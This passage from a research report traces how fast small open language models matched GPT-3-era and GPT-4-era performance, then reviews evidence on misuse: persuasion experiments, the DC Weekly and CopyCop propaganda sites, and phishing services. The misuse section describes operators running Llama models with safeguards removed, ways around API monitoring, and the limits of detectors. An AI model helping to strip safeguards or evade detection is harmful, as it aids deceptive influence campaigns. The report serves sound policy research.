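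"Small enough for a phone" here means about 4 billion parameters or fewer, because Microsoft ran the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini on an iPhone 14 at reading speed. OpenGPT-2 is well under that limit and takes up about 0.75 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, but in 2019 developers had no practical tools for compressing a language model that far.

### GPT-2: six months

On 20 August 2019, OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet published a full-size replica of GPT-2. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, published one called OpenGPT-2. They had rebuilt the training text from OpenAI's description, and they put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, close to Karpathy's later estimate for the original. They reported that their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2.

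They had adapted their code from Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced in May 2019, within four months of GPT-2's announcement. Grover's makers trained it to write fake news so that they could learn to detect it. Like GPT-2's, its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, and they too held it back at first, sharing it only with researchers who applied.

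The software company Salesforce published CTRL, with 1.6 billion parameters, in September. Google followed in October with T5, whose largest version had 11 billion, though it designed T5 for tasks such as translation and summarising rather than open-ended prose. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November, an equivalent had been public for two and a half months. The public had therefore gone without such a model for only six of the nine months that OpenAI held GPT-2 back.

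### GPT-3: two to three and a half years

EleutherAI, then a volunteer group, set out to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. It released a 2.7-billion-parameter model in March 2021, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J a few months later and a 20-billion-parameter model in February 2022. GPT-J performed about as well as the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold through its API, but worse than the full model.

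Meta was the first to match GPT-3's size. It released OPT-175B on 2 May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3, to researchers who applied, for non-commercial use only. In July BigScience, an international project led by Hugging Face, released the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM for anyone to download. Neither matched GPT-3's ability, and both scored at least ten points below the original GPT-3 on MMLU in HELM, Stanford University's standardised comparison of language models. GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University in Beijing released to applicants that August, was the first open model of this size to match GPT-3 on MMLU, with 44.8% against 43.9%.

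Large companies had overtaken GPT-3 before open models did, but they didn't release their models. DeepMind announced Gopher, which scored 60.0% on MMLU, in December 2021, 18 months after GPT-3. Epoch AI's database lists Gopher, Chinchilla, Google's PaLM and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing model as unreleased. Open models therefore took a long time to overtake GPT-3 partly because OpenAI's competitors also withheld their weights.

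The wait ended in February 2023, when Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most tests. Meta gave the weights only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them within about a week. In July Meta released Llama 2 much more freely, and the 7-billion-parameter version scored a point or two above GPT-3 on MMLU. Two Chinese models of similar size, ChatGLM2-6B and InternLM-7B, had come out a few weeks earlier with comparable scores, so the date in the table is more certain than the model named there. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, followed in December 2023 and scored 56.3% on MMLU in Microsoft's tests, a lead over GPT-3 too large for contamination to explain easily.

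Counting Flan-T5-XL would cut the lag for both small categories to 29 months. Google released this 3-billion-parameter model in October 2022 and reported that it scored about 52% on MMLU. But Google had trained it to follow instructions, using many question-answering exercises, and GPT-3 had no such training.

The dates move the other way on HellaSwag. In the Qwen team's tables, Mistral 7B was the earliest model with fewer than 10 billion parameters to beat GPT-3 on that test. It was released in September 2023, 40 months after GPT-3. A year later, neither Qwen2.5-3B nor Gemma 2 2B had reached GPT-3's score.

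### GPT-3.5: a moving target

OpenAI kept updating GPT-3.5, so the lag depends on which version and start date are used. The table shows small open models that matched GPT-3.5 on several measures, with lags in months.

| Measure | Version of GPT-3.5 Turbo | Small open model that equalled it | Since that version | Since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | June 2023 | Llama 3 8B, April 2024 | 10 | 17 |
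| Epoch AI's index | November 2023 | Phi-3-small, May 2024 | 6 | 18 |
| Epoch AI's index | January 2024 | Llama 3 8B, April 2024 | 3 | 17 |
| Microsoft's 20 tests | November 2023 | Phi-3-small, May 2024 | 6 | 18 |
| Arena votes on hard prompts | January 2024 | Gemma 2 9B, June 2024 | 5 | 19 |
| TriviaQA | November 2023 | none that Microsoft tested | – | – |

The lag is 17 to 19 months when measured from the release of ChatGPT, and 3 to 10 months when measured from the release of each GPT-3.5 version. OpenAI released the first model of the GPT-3.5 series on 15 March 2022, and counting from then adds more than eight months to every figure in the last column. The lag for phone-sized models is less certain. Phi-3-mini matches two of the three GPT-3.5 versions on the index, but it loses to GPT-3.5 in votes on hard prompts. Gemma 3 4B, released in March 2025, wins those votes, which would make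 the lag 27 months.

The index figures come from Epoch AI's May 2026 edition. Epoch's separate model pages give lower scores for some of the same models, so only scores from one edition are comparable. The May edition puts the three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo at 112.9, 117.9 and 114.2, Llama 2 70B at 113.1, Llama 3 8B at 115.9 and Phi-3-mini at 116.6. Most of the uncertainty ranges are 6 to 13 points wide and they overlap, so Llama 2 70B at best tied with GPT-3.5 after eight months. Llama 3 70B, released in April 2024, had a clearer lead with a score of 122.7.

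The index also seems to overrate models that are good at exams. It gives Phi-3-small 121.3, only half a point below the June 2023 version of GPT-4, although Arena voters rank Phi-3-small below GPT-3.5 on hard prompts.

### Does capability density double every three months?

Several researchers have tried to turn dates like these into a rate. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, defined a model's capability density as follows:

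density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective number of parameters is how many a standard reference model would need to match its score. Density is that number divided by the model's actual number of parameters, so a 2-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

To estimate how the reference model's score depends on its size, the researchers trained models of six sizes, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter, and fitted a formula for their prediction error. Models this small mostly guess on exams, so the researchers used larger open models to work out how prediction error translates into exam scores. They then calculated how large a reference model trained on a trillion tokens would have to be to earn any given score.

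They applied this to 29 open base models and five tests: MMLU, MATH, HumanEval, MBPP and BigBench-Hard. The highest density achieved so far rose steadily on a logarithmic scale:

ln(highest density) ≈ 0.007 × days + constant

Density doubles when the first term grows by ln 2 (0.693), which takes 99 days, or about 3.3 months. The doubling time is about 3.5 months in the 2025 version of the paper, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The researchers' example is MiniCPM-1, a model with 2.4 billion parameters. In February 2024 it matched Mistral 7B, a model from four months earlier with about three times as many parameters. According to Tsinghua University, the same team makes the MiniCPM models, so the team has an interest in density as a measure of quality.

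Xiao and colleagues warn that the rate depends on the tests and the reference model. Another weakness is that the method extrapolates from a curve fitted to models below a billion parameters to models many times larger. It also compares every model with a reference trained on a trillion tokens, so a model trained on 15 trillion gets a higher density just for its longer training. That is fair if only memory use matters, but the higher density doesn't mean that developers have found a better way to train.

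The small models that passed GPT-3 provide a rough check on the claimed rate. On MMLU, Llama 2 7B reached GPT-3's level in July 2023 and Qwen2.5-0.5B did so in September 2024. Model size therefore fell 14-fold in 14 months, halving every 3.7 months, which is close to the claimed rate. But Qwen2.5-0.5B's lead over GPT-3 is small enough that contamination could explain it. With Gemma 2 2B as the endpoint instead, size halved only about every nine months.

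The three-month doubling rule fails on HellaSwag. Mistral 7B beat GPT-3 in September 2023, so by the rule a model with about 600 million parameters should have done so a year later, but models with five times as many still fell short. On TriviaQA, density fell, since Mistral 7B beat both Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-small, which came out the following spring. The rule therefore describes skills that developers were training for, such as maths and code, much better than it describes knowledge or everyday language.

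### Slower estimates based on compute and price

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) measured the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance. It used results from 2012 to 2023 on standard text benchmarks drawn from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, which test how well a model predicts the next token. About 230 models had enough published detail to include.

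"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of about 5 to 14 months. The estimate uses Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for prediction error, modified so that each parameter and token counts for more every year, at the rate that best fits the data. The paper also found that developers' growing use of compute improved the models more than better methods did.

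Compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so the two kinds of saving combine:

1 ÷ (halving time for compute) = 1 ÷ (halving time for parameters) + 1 ÷ (halving time for text)

The training compute needed to reach a given level of performance can therefore halve every eight months while the model size needed falls faster, if developers train their small models on much more text, as Meta did with Llama 3 8B.

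Phi-2 is a check on this estimate. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a thirteenth of GPT-3's. A 13-fold reduction in 42 months is a halving every 11 months, within the range Ho and colleagues give but slower than their central figure. Phi-2 scored 12 points higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, so the true reduction was larger. But the calculation ignores the compute behind the larger models that generated some of Phi-2's training text.

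Prices lead to a similar figure. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined test results with the prices companies charged for running models from April 2024 to late 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. After restricting the data to open models, where competition keeps profit margins low, and removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attributed a roughly threefold yearly fall to better methods, which is a halving about every seven and a half months. Among all the models they studied, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

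### The 142-fold claim

According to Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU in 2022 was PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. By 2024, Phi-3-mini had done it with 3.8 billion, a widely quoted 142-fold reduction.

The AI Index starts from the wrong model. DeepMind published Chinchilla, which scored 67.6% with 70 billion parameters, on 29 March 2022, six days before Google published PaLM. Starting from Chinchilla, the parameter count fell 18-fold in 25 months, halving about every six months, compared with every three and a half on the AI Index's figures.

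Much of the 142-fold fall also comes from PaLM being larger than it needed to be. PaLM had about eight times as many parameters as Chinchilla and used about four times the compute, but did about as well on the exam.

The AI Index series runs from PaLM through LLaMA-65B, Llama 2 34B and Mistral 7B to Phi-3-mini, which mixes closed and open models. Google never released PaLM's weights, and Meta never released those of Llama 2 34B. Among open models alone, the parameter count fell 17-fold in 14 months, from LLaMA-65B in February 2023 to Phi-3-mini in April 2024. It halved every three and a half months, as fast as Xiao and colleagues found for open models in the same period. Open models were catching up, though, since LLaMA-65B had only just reached the level Chinchilla had reached 11 months earlier.

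The model size needed to pass 60% kept falling after the AI Index's endpoint. Qwen2.5-1.5B narrowly passed in September 2024, so the size shrank about 47-fold in the 30 months after Chinchilla, or by half every five and a half months.

### What a home computer can run

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated how far models that run on one gaming graphics card trail the best models anywhere. It first worked out the largest model that fits:

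memory needed = weights + working memory for the conversation + overhead

At roughly 4 bits per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 13.6 gigabytes for its weights, 6.6 for a conversation of 8,000 tokens and 2 for overhead, which just fits on Nvidia's RTX 4090. The newer RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, can hold a model with about 40 billion parameters. Epoch AI fitted one trend line to the best models within those limits and another to the best models of any kind, and measured the average time between the two lines.

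| Measure | Average lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (a composite of several tests) | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (the harder version of MMLU) | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 7.4 |
| Chatbot Arena ratings | 12.4 |

Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Its table fits that warning, since the lag is longest when measured by users' votes, which are harder to train for than a fixed exam. But Arena ratings were rising faster for the models that fit on one card (125 points a year) than for the best models overall (80), so the gap was closing.

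This report counts a model as small if it has at most 10 billion parameters, so a 40-billion-parameter model is too large. For small models, the natural next comparison after GPT-3.5 is GPT-4. OpenAI never published GPT-4's size, but Epoch AI's table lists it at 1.8 trillion parameters. On GPQA, where guessing scores 25%, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 31%. Less than a year later, Llama 3 8B scored 30%.

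By 2025 several small models had roughly doubled GPT-4's score. EXAONE Deep 7.8B, from the South Korean company LG, scored 62.6% in March, two years after GPT-4's release. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 8B that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on output from its own larger model scored 61% in May, and Tencent's Hunyuan 4B scored 61.1% in August. DeepSeek's version also scored 74% on MMLU-Pro, the same as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. Unlike GPT-4, these are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and so use many more tokens on each answer. The comparison is still a fair measure of what a small set of weights can do.

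GPT-4's lead was longer when measured by users' votes. The smallest model in Epoch AI's table to reach GPT-4's Arena rating of 1275 is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, from August 2025, with about 22 billion parameters. The best-rated model below 10 billion parameters, Llama 3 8B, is rated 1225. However, the table favours models close to the largest size a graphics card can run, and it has no Arena rating for many of the newest small models.

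### Open models in 2026

There is less evidence on the small models of 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B scores 37.4% on MMLU-Pro, while Llama 3 8B scores between 35.4% and 41% in different tests. If the two models perform equally well, the size needed for that score fell tenfold in about two years, or by half every seven months. Qwen3.5-0.8B's score puts a model with fewer than a billion parameters near the level of GPT-3.5, but well below the 49% scored by Claude 2, which Anthropic released in July 2023.

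In April 2026, Google and Alibaba also released larger open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which fall within Epoch AI's size limit for a single RTX 5090. Neither has a score in the May edition of the index, so it doesn't show how far models that run on a home computer trailed the frontier that spring.

Epoch AI found that open models of any size lagged the best models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. An open model could therefore count as having caught up with a slightly lower score. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months.

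The Chinese company Moonshot released the open model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scores 151.6, above the 150.2 of GPT-5 Pro from October 2025 but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025. Under the stricter rule, it had therefore overtaken the frontier as it stood five months earlier.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of its findings, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and of 6 to 7 months in cyber ability a year later. Both lags are far shorter than the 26 months that GPT-3 stayed ahead of any open model of its size. But the leading open models are huge. The first model in Moonshot's Kimi K2 series has about a trillion parameters and needs a server full of data-centre chips. A government or a company can run such a model four months behind the frontier, but someone with a phone or an ordinary laptop has to wait considerably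 longer for similar ability.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the four-month estimate may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers tune more aggressively to the public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, and the index can only score models with enough public results. A model that a company keeps to itself, as DeepMind did with Gopher, extends the real lead but isn't counted in the estimate.

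## Whether the feared misuse appeared

People have misused language models stronger than GPT-2 in most of the ways OpenAI feared in 2019. Spammers promoted dubious medical products with GPT-3, a fake American newspaper rewrote its articles with an OpenAI model, and a Russian propaganda network probably runs versions of Llama 3 8B on its own servers. But published records contain little about how many people read this text, and they don't show that it changed many minds.

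Researchers have also shown people machine-written text in experiments and then asked them what they believe. These experiments are much better at measuring whether the text persuades readers, but the readers are paid volunteers who might never have come across it otherwise.

### How credible readers found GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI's partners Sarah Kreps, of Cornell University, and Miles McCain tested GPT-2's fake news on readers. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports the results. In the early tests, a person picked out the most readable articles. Readers found these credible about 66% of the time when the 355-million-parameter version had written them, and about 75% of the time for the two larger versions.

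In October 2019 Kreps and McCain took the human editor out of their test of GPT-2, because a spammer who wants thousands of articles won't read them all. Each version of GPT-2 continued the first sentence of a New York Times article about a seized North Korean cargo ship 300 times, and a simple program removed stray advertisements. For each version, 200 people read one story each and rated from 1 to 4 how believable, accurate and clear it was. They added the three ratings and rescaled the total to a range of 1 to 10.

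The full model's average of 6.91, which OpenAI cited when it released the model, corresponds to an average answer of about 3 out of 4. Nineteen of the full model's 200 readers gave it top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the next smaller version.

Larger versions improved more on accuracy than on clarity or believability, but believability mattered more to readers. Those who noticed errors often explained them away because the story seemed plausible, though one objected to a story in which the United States and North Korea had fought two nuclear wars. Several suspected "fake news", but nobody wrote that a machine might be the author.

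The October test compared the three versions only with each other, and it measured whether readers found a story credible, not whether the story changed their opinions. It therefore shows that GPT-2 could, without human help, write text that passed for a careless journalist's work, but not that the text could persuade anyone.

### Propaganda from GPT-3

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) measured persuasion directly in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* They started with six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably backed by Iran or Russia. For each, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the article's main point and three propaganda articles on other subjects as style examples, then had it write three new articles.

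In December 2021 the researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person read articles on two of six topics and said how much they agreed with each article's main claim, such as that most US drone strikes in the Middle East have targeted civilians. They gave their opinions on the other four topics without reading anything, and these answers served as the baseline.

| What people had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
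|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all of them | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, from a prompt that a fluent English speaker had tidied | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best of GPT-3's three articles on each topic, from the tidied prompt | 52.7% |

GPT-3's articles, produced with almost no human work, raised agreement by 19 percentage points, compared with 23 for articles by real propagandists. After a person removed the two GPT-3 articles that missed the point, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

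The 52.7% in the last row is less impressive because the researchers picked the best articles using the survey's own results, so some of them scored well partly by luck. A propagandist would have to guess beforehand which article would work.

The human benchmark was also low, since only 38.7% of readers found the real propaganda trustworthy and about half thought it well written. GPT-3 matched or beat it on those measures too. The experiment didn't include any open model, but it shows that GPT-3 could replace the people who wrote these six articles, which is close to what OpenAI had feared from GPT-2.

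### How much size adds to persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested open models with as few as 70 million parameters in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025). They had 24 models write 720 messages of 150 to 250 words on ten American policy issues, and fine-tuned all the open models on the same examples so that only the models themselves differed. In April and May 2024 they surveyed 25,982 American adults and compared the opinions of those who had read a message with the opinions of those who had read nothing.

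A model of average size in the study, about 38 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. Each doubling of size added only about 0.9 points, and the best-fitting curve flattened out even sooner. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B, with about 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than GPT-4 Turbo or Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, the strongest models in the study. No model was significantly more persuasive than messages the researchers wrote.

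The likely reason is that a short political message is easy to write. Hackenburg and colleagues scored each message for whether it was coherent, kept to the topic and argued for the right side. Models that often failed these checks persuaded nobody, while the strongest models already had perfect scores and could not improve on them. The analysis was exploratory, but it fits the results for GPT-2, whose errors readers mostly overlooked.

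Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a larger set of experiments in which people talked with the model instead of reading one message. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, they recruited 76,977 British adults and had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Talking with GPT-4o moved people about 3 points further than reading a 200-word message from it, a gain of 41%. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

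Size mattered only modestly here as well. Ten times as much training compute added 1.6 points, with a 95% range of 1.1 to 2.1. GPT-3 took about ten times as much compute to train as Gemma 2 2B, so compute alone would give it an advantage of less than 2 points. Later training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o from August 2024 and March 2025, which the researchers believed to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points.

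### The small Llama model that matched GPT-4o

In the conversation study, extra training for persuasion raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an updated version of Meta's small open model, from about 6 points to about 9. This matched or slightly exceeded the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The lead researcher, Kobi Hackenburg, said in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems".

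That description is misleading, because fine-tuning the small model itself did almost nothing. The researchers tried two methods on Llama 3.1 8B and on a version about 50 times as large:

- They fine-tuned the models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This added 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.
- They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn the Llama model wrote at least 12 replies and GPT-4o chose one. This added 2.3 points, averaged over both sizes.

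So the gain came from a much larger closed model choosing among the small model's outputs. The researchers had fine-tuned the larger model through OpenAI's service, so OpenAI could cut off a propagandist who copied the method exactly. An open model might choose just as well, but the study didn't test that. The propagandist would also need tens of thousands of conversations with people whose opinions they had measured before and after.

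Llama 3.1 8B without the extra training is better evidence of what someone can do alone with a laptop. It moved opinion by about 6 points, roughly two-thirds as much as the August 2024 GPT-4o did.

Llama 3.1 8B could persuade people despite its weak grasp of facts. Models persuaded best when they made many checkable claims, even if some were false, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. In fact-checking, roughly 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's claims were rated more inaccurate than accurate, about the same share as for OpenAI's far larger GPT-4.5. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better.

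### What these surveys leave out

Participants in these experiments were paid to read the text. People scrolling through a news feed can skip it, and few people would choose to discuss planning law with a chatbot for nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues call this perhaps the most important limit on their results, since people may be least willing to have the long, detailed conversations that persuade best.

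A language model could do much of the writing for a real campaign, but the campaign also has to reach people, which takes websites, social media accounts and sympathisers with followers. During the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people, published almost 1,000 items a week through 470 pages, accounts and groups, and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Researchers still disagree about how much difference the operation made.

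Surveys that show each person a single article may also understate the danger, because they can't measure the effect of repetition. People are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before, and campaigns exploit this by posting the same message from many accounts. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes the worry that AI could make such repetition more effective. Goldstein and colleagues note that a propagandist could show people many articles that make the same point in different words, which would also be harder to recognise as a campaign.

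Surveys also don't measure cost, which was central to OpenAI's original concern. If a machine and a human propagandist persuade equally well, the machine's only advantage is that it is faster and cheaper. Researchers have to study actual campaigns to find out how much that helps propagandists.

### What OpenAI saw

In 2019 OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements, looking for people who planned to misuse GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential abusers into three groups: curious or ideological people with little skill, programmers who could build a spam tool, and well-funded organisations such as state-sponsored groups.

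The researchers found people on forums discussing misuse of GPT-2, but no actual misuse. They attributed the discussion to press coverage after the announcement, and it had declined by mid-May. The people discussing misuse seemed to understand little about machine learning. But forums mostly reveal less skilled actors, and the researchers wrote that they could not rule out work by states or sophisticated criminals. They also wrote that they knew several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

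These results are little evidence about the full GPT-2, which OpenAI had withheld for the whole period. They do cover the 124-million-parameter version, which anyone could download from February 2019. Other researchers had shown that this version, once fine-tuned, could already write fake Amazon and Yelp reviews that convinced people, though the best detector identified them with up to 97% accuracy.

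OpenAI could monitor GPT-3 much more closely, because every request went through its servers. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI had detected and stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse the model. Disinformation was less prominent than the company had expected. Its examples of what it found instead were spam for dubious medical products and users who role-played racist fantasies. OpenAI had correctly named spam as a possible harm in 2019, although it had concentrated on something else.

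OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. A pilot study then showed that the limit had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content could be the greater risk.

OpenAI's account doesn't include totals by type of abuse, so outsiders can't calculate how common each type was or whether it became rarer. The company wrote that it was exploring ways to share such statistics.

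Covert propaganda did appear later. Hackenburg and colleagues note that OpenAI has confirmed that several state actors used its models to build and run influence operations. A report from OpenAI (2025) on malicious uses of its models lists covert influence operations, scams, spam, child exploitation and malicious cyber activity among the abuses the company tries to prevent. Three of these are close to the fears of 2019, but the list doesn't show how much of each OpenAI finds.

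### A fake newspaper that switched to AI

In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University revealed that DC Weekly, which presented itself as a Washington news site, belonged to a Russian influence operation. Its journalists were invented. Until September 2023 it mostly copied articles word for word from other outlets, such as the Russian state broadcaster RT. It then began rewriting them with a language model, and one article still carried a note saying it was generated with "OpenAI's GPT-3 language model". The note is weak evidence of the exact version, so the site may have used GPT-3.5, but it suggests an OpenAI model.

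Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected 22,889 of the site's articles from April to November 2023 and compared those from before and after the switch. Output had fallen sharply in the two months before the switch, so they left those months out of the main comparison. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier period before those months, and its articles covered a wider range of topics. The researchers can't rule out that something else changed at the same time.

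They then tested 20 of the articles on Ukraine, ten from each period, with 880 American adults. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. With only ten articles per period, the test could have missed a modest loss of quality. Still, the result agrees with the GPT-3 experiment, and these articles came from working propagandists.

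The AI let the site's operators reword copied articles so that a search no longer turned up the originals, and give ordinary news a political slant. It saved them little on writing, since copying had already been free. One leftover note recorded that an article favoured Republicans and Trump. The operators could also draw on mainstream outlets and translate Russian state media.

Most of this material served to make the site look like a real newspaper, so that readers would trust the dozen or more invented stories it carried, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated one of these stories, which claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues describe the invented stories as carefully crafted, and don't report that a language model wrote them. A language model therefore did help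 a false story spread widely, but probably more by producing the surrounding material than by writing the story itself.

DC Weekly also shows the limits of control through an API. The site published AI-written text for at least ten weeks before the BBC report. The paper doesn't establish whether OpenAI noticed.

### CopyCop and its own Llama models

CopyCop is the security company Recorded Future's name for the Russian network that grew out of these sites. Recorded Future (2024) linked it to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow and the reported owner of DC Weekly. Dougan has said he owns many of the newer sites but denies they are part of a Russian influence operation. In June 2024, Recorded Future (2024) counted 120 new websites with more than 1,000 invented journalists.

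The CopyCop network had created more than 300 sites in 2025 by September, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). It had begun publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, and had stopped relying on Western companies' APIs. Recorded Future concluded that CopyCop instead runs "uncensored" versions of Llama 3, with the safeguards trained away or removed, on its own servers. US officials and the Washington Post say Russia's military intelligence agency paid for the servers.

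The case for this rests on several clues:

- Dougan told a meeting in Moscow in January 2025 that he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles with which to fine-tune Western models, and mentioned an uncensored Llama.
- A French television interview showed code on his screen that calls Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own computer.
- A February 2025 article on one of the sites included a leftover note that the model's knowledge ended in January 2023, which is close to the March 2023 date that Recorded Future gives for the Llama model.

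From these clues the company names two likely models, both with 8 billion parameters, but choosing them because they are the most popular uncensored versions is a guess. The report also refers to both Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 inconsistently, though the smallest version of each has 8 billion parameters. CopyCop very likely runs an open model itself, and the model is fairly likely to be small.

If so, a state-backed campaign has chosen a model of a size that matches GPT-3.5 on many tests. Dougan complained that Western models had a Western bias and were no good for amplifying Russian news, so money probably wasn't the reason for the choice.

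The small model may have made the work harder. Recorded Future thinks that removing a model's safeguards can damage its ability to follow instructions, and it found articles that contained the model's requests for clarification instead of the text the operators wanted. But DC Weekly had left similar model text in its articles while using OpenAI's model, so careless operators are at least as good an explanation.

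Recorded Future writes that stories from the CopyCop network routinely reach categories three and four on the Breakout Scale, and have reached category five. The scale has six categories for how far an influence campaign spreads, from staying within a single community on one platform to provoking a political response. It does not measure how many people saw or believed a story, and the report gives no audience figures.

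Most of the sites seem to have had little impact. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried CopyCop's own stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 just republished rewritten news, as DC Weekly had. One of the six carried a made-up "exclusive" about a planned Russian attack on Ukraine. The story ended with a note about the aims of the rewrite, so the model had worked on the false story itself. Other Russian networks then spread it. Recorded Future sells tools for tracking such campaigns, which gives it a reason to present them as important.

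### Phishing and impersonation

Criminals have built services on open models too. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes earlier research that examined 212 real cases and identified eight language models behind criminal services. These services write phishing emails, build phishing websites and generate code for attacks. Some run on uncensored models, often made by altering a legitimate model.

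Makers of criminal tools can build them on closed or open models. In The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025*, a security researcher said that xAI, which sells access to its Grok models through an API, might be able to recognize a criminal tool by its standard instructions and cut it off. Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, is different because hackers can host it themselves. This shows that criminals have used open models, but not that small ones were enough for them, because Mixtral has several times more parameters than the small models this report covers.

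There is less evidence on impersonation. CopyCop has published a false article under the name of a real Romanian journalist and built a copy of a French public broadcaster's website, but Recorded Future doesn't attribute either specifically to a language model. Many of the network's other impersonations are doctored videos, which a text model can't make. The invented journalists are the clearest case of machine-written false identities, but they don't impersonate any real person.

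### Why the records are lopsided

The number of published cases depends on more than the amount of misuse:

recorded misuse = actual misuse × chance that someone notices it × chance that they publish it

An API provider can log requests, so it may notice abusers before they publish anything. With an open model, outsiders see only what the user publishes and have to work out that a machine wrote it.

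If a provider detected and reported half of the abuse on its API, while outsiders detected and reported one in fifty cases involving open models, ten reported cases of each would mean 20 actual cases on the API and 500 involving open models. Nobody knows the real rates, so more reported cases for one kind of model don't show that people misuse it more.

Automatic detectors can't reliably show whether misuse occurred. In November 2019 OpenAI released one that was about 95% accurate on the full GPT-2's text. Suppose it is equally accurate on human and machine text, and that 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written. It would flag 95 of those but also about 495 human-written articles, so only 16% of the flagged articles would be machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, the lower end of the range OpenAI said a useful detector would need, the share would be about 91%.

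Fine-tuning makes detection even harder. OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on extremist writing and ran a detector on the output. The detector missed most of the generated text, but it almost never flagged human writing. If it flags even one or two per cent of a website's articles, an investigator therefore has good reason to look more closely at the site.

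Investigators have often relied on operators' mistakes. DC Weekly and CopyCop, for example, both published articles that still contained notes from the model. An operator who proofreads would be much harder to catch, as would someone using a model at home to write a few hundred fake reviews.

Researchers can at least find some of the machines. *Silent Brothers*, by the security company SentinelLABS and its partner Censys, describes a scan of the internet for computers running Ollama, the program that appeared on Dougan's screen. But a scan finds only computers that their owners have left reachable from the internet, and running an open model is legal and usually harmless, so the number of machines found doesn't measure how many people misuse the models.

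This imbalance also affects how serious the cases look. OpenAI's count of hundreds of actors includes people it stopped early, who may have done no harm. Open-model cases become public mainly when a campaign has grown large enough for professionals to investigate, so CopyCop, with more than 300 websites and a state sponsor, is probably far from typical.

### How far the two kinds of evidence agree

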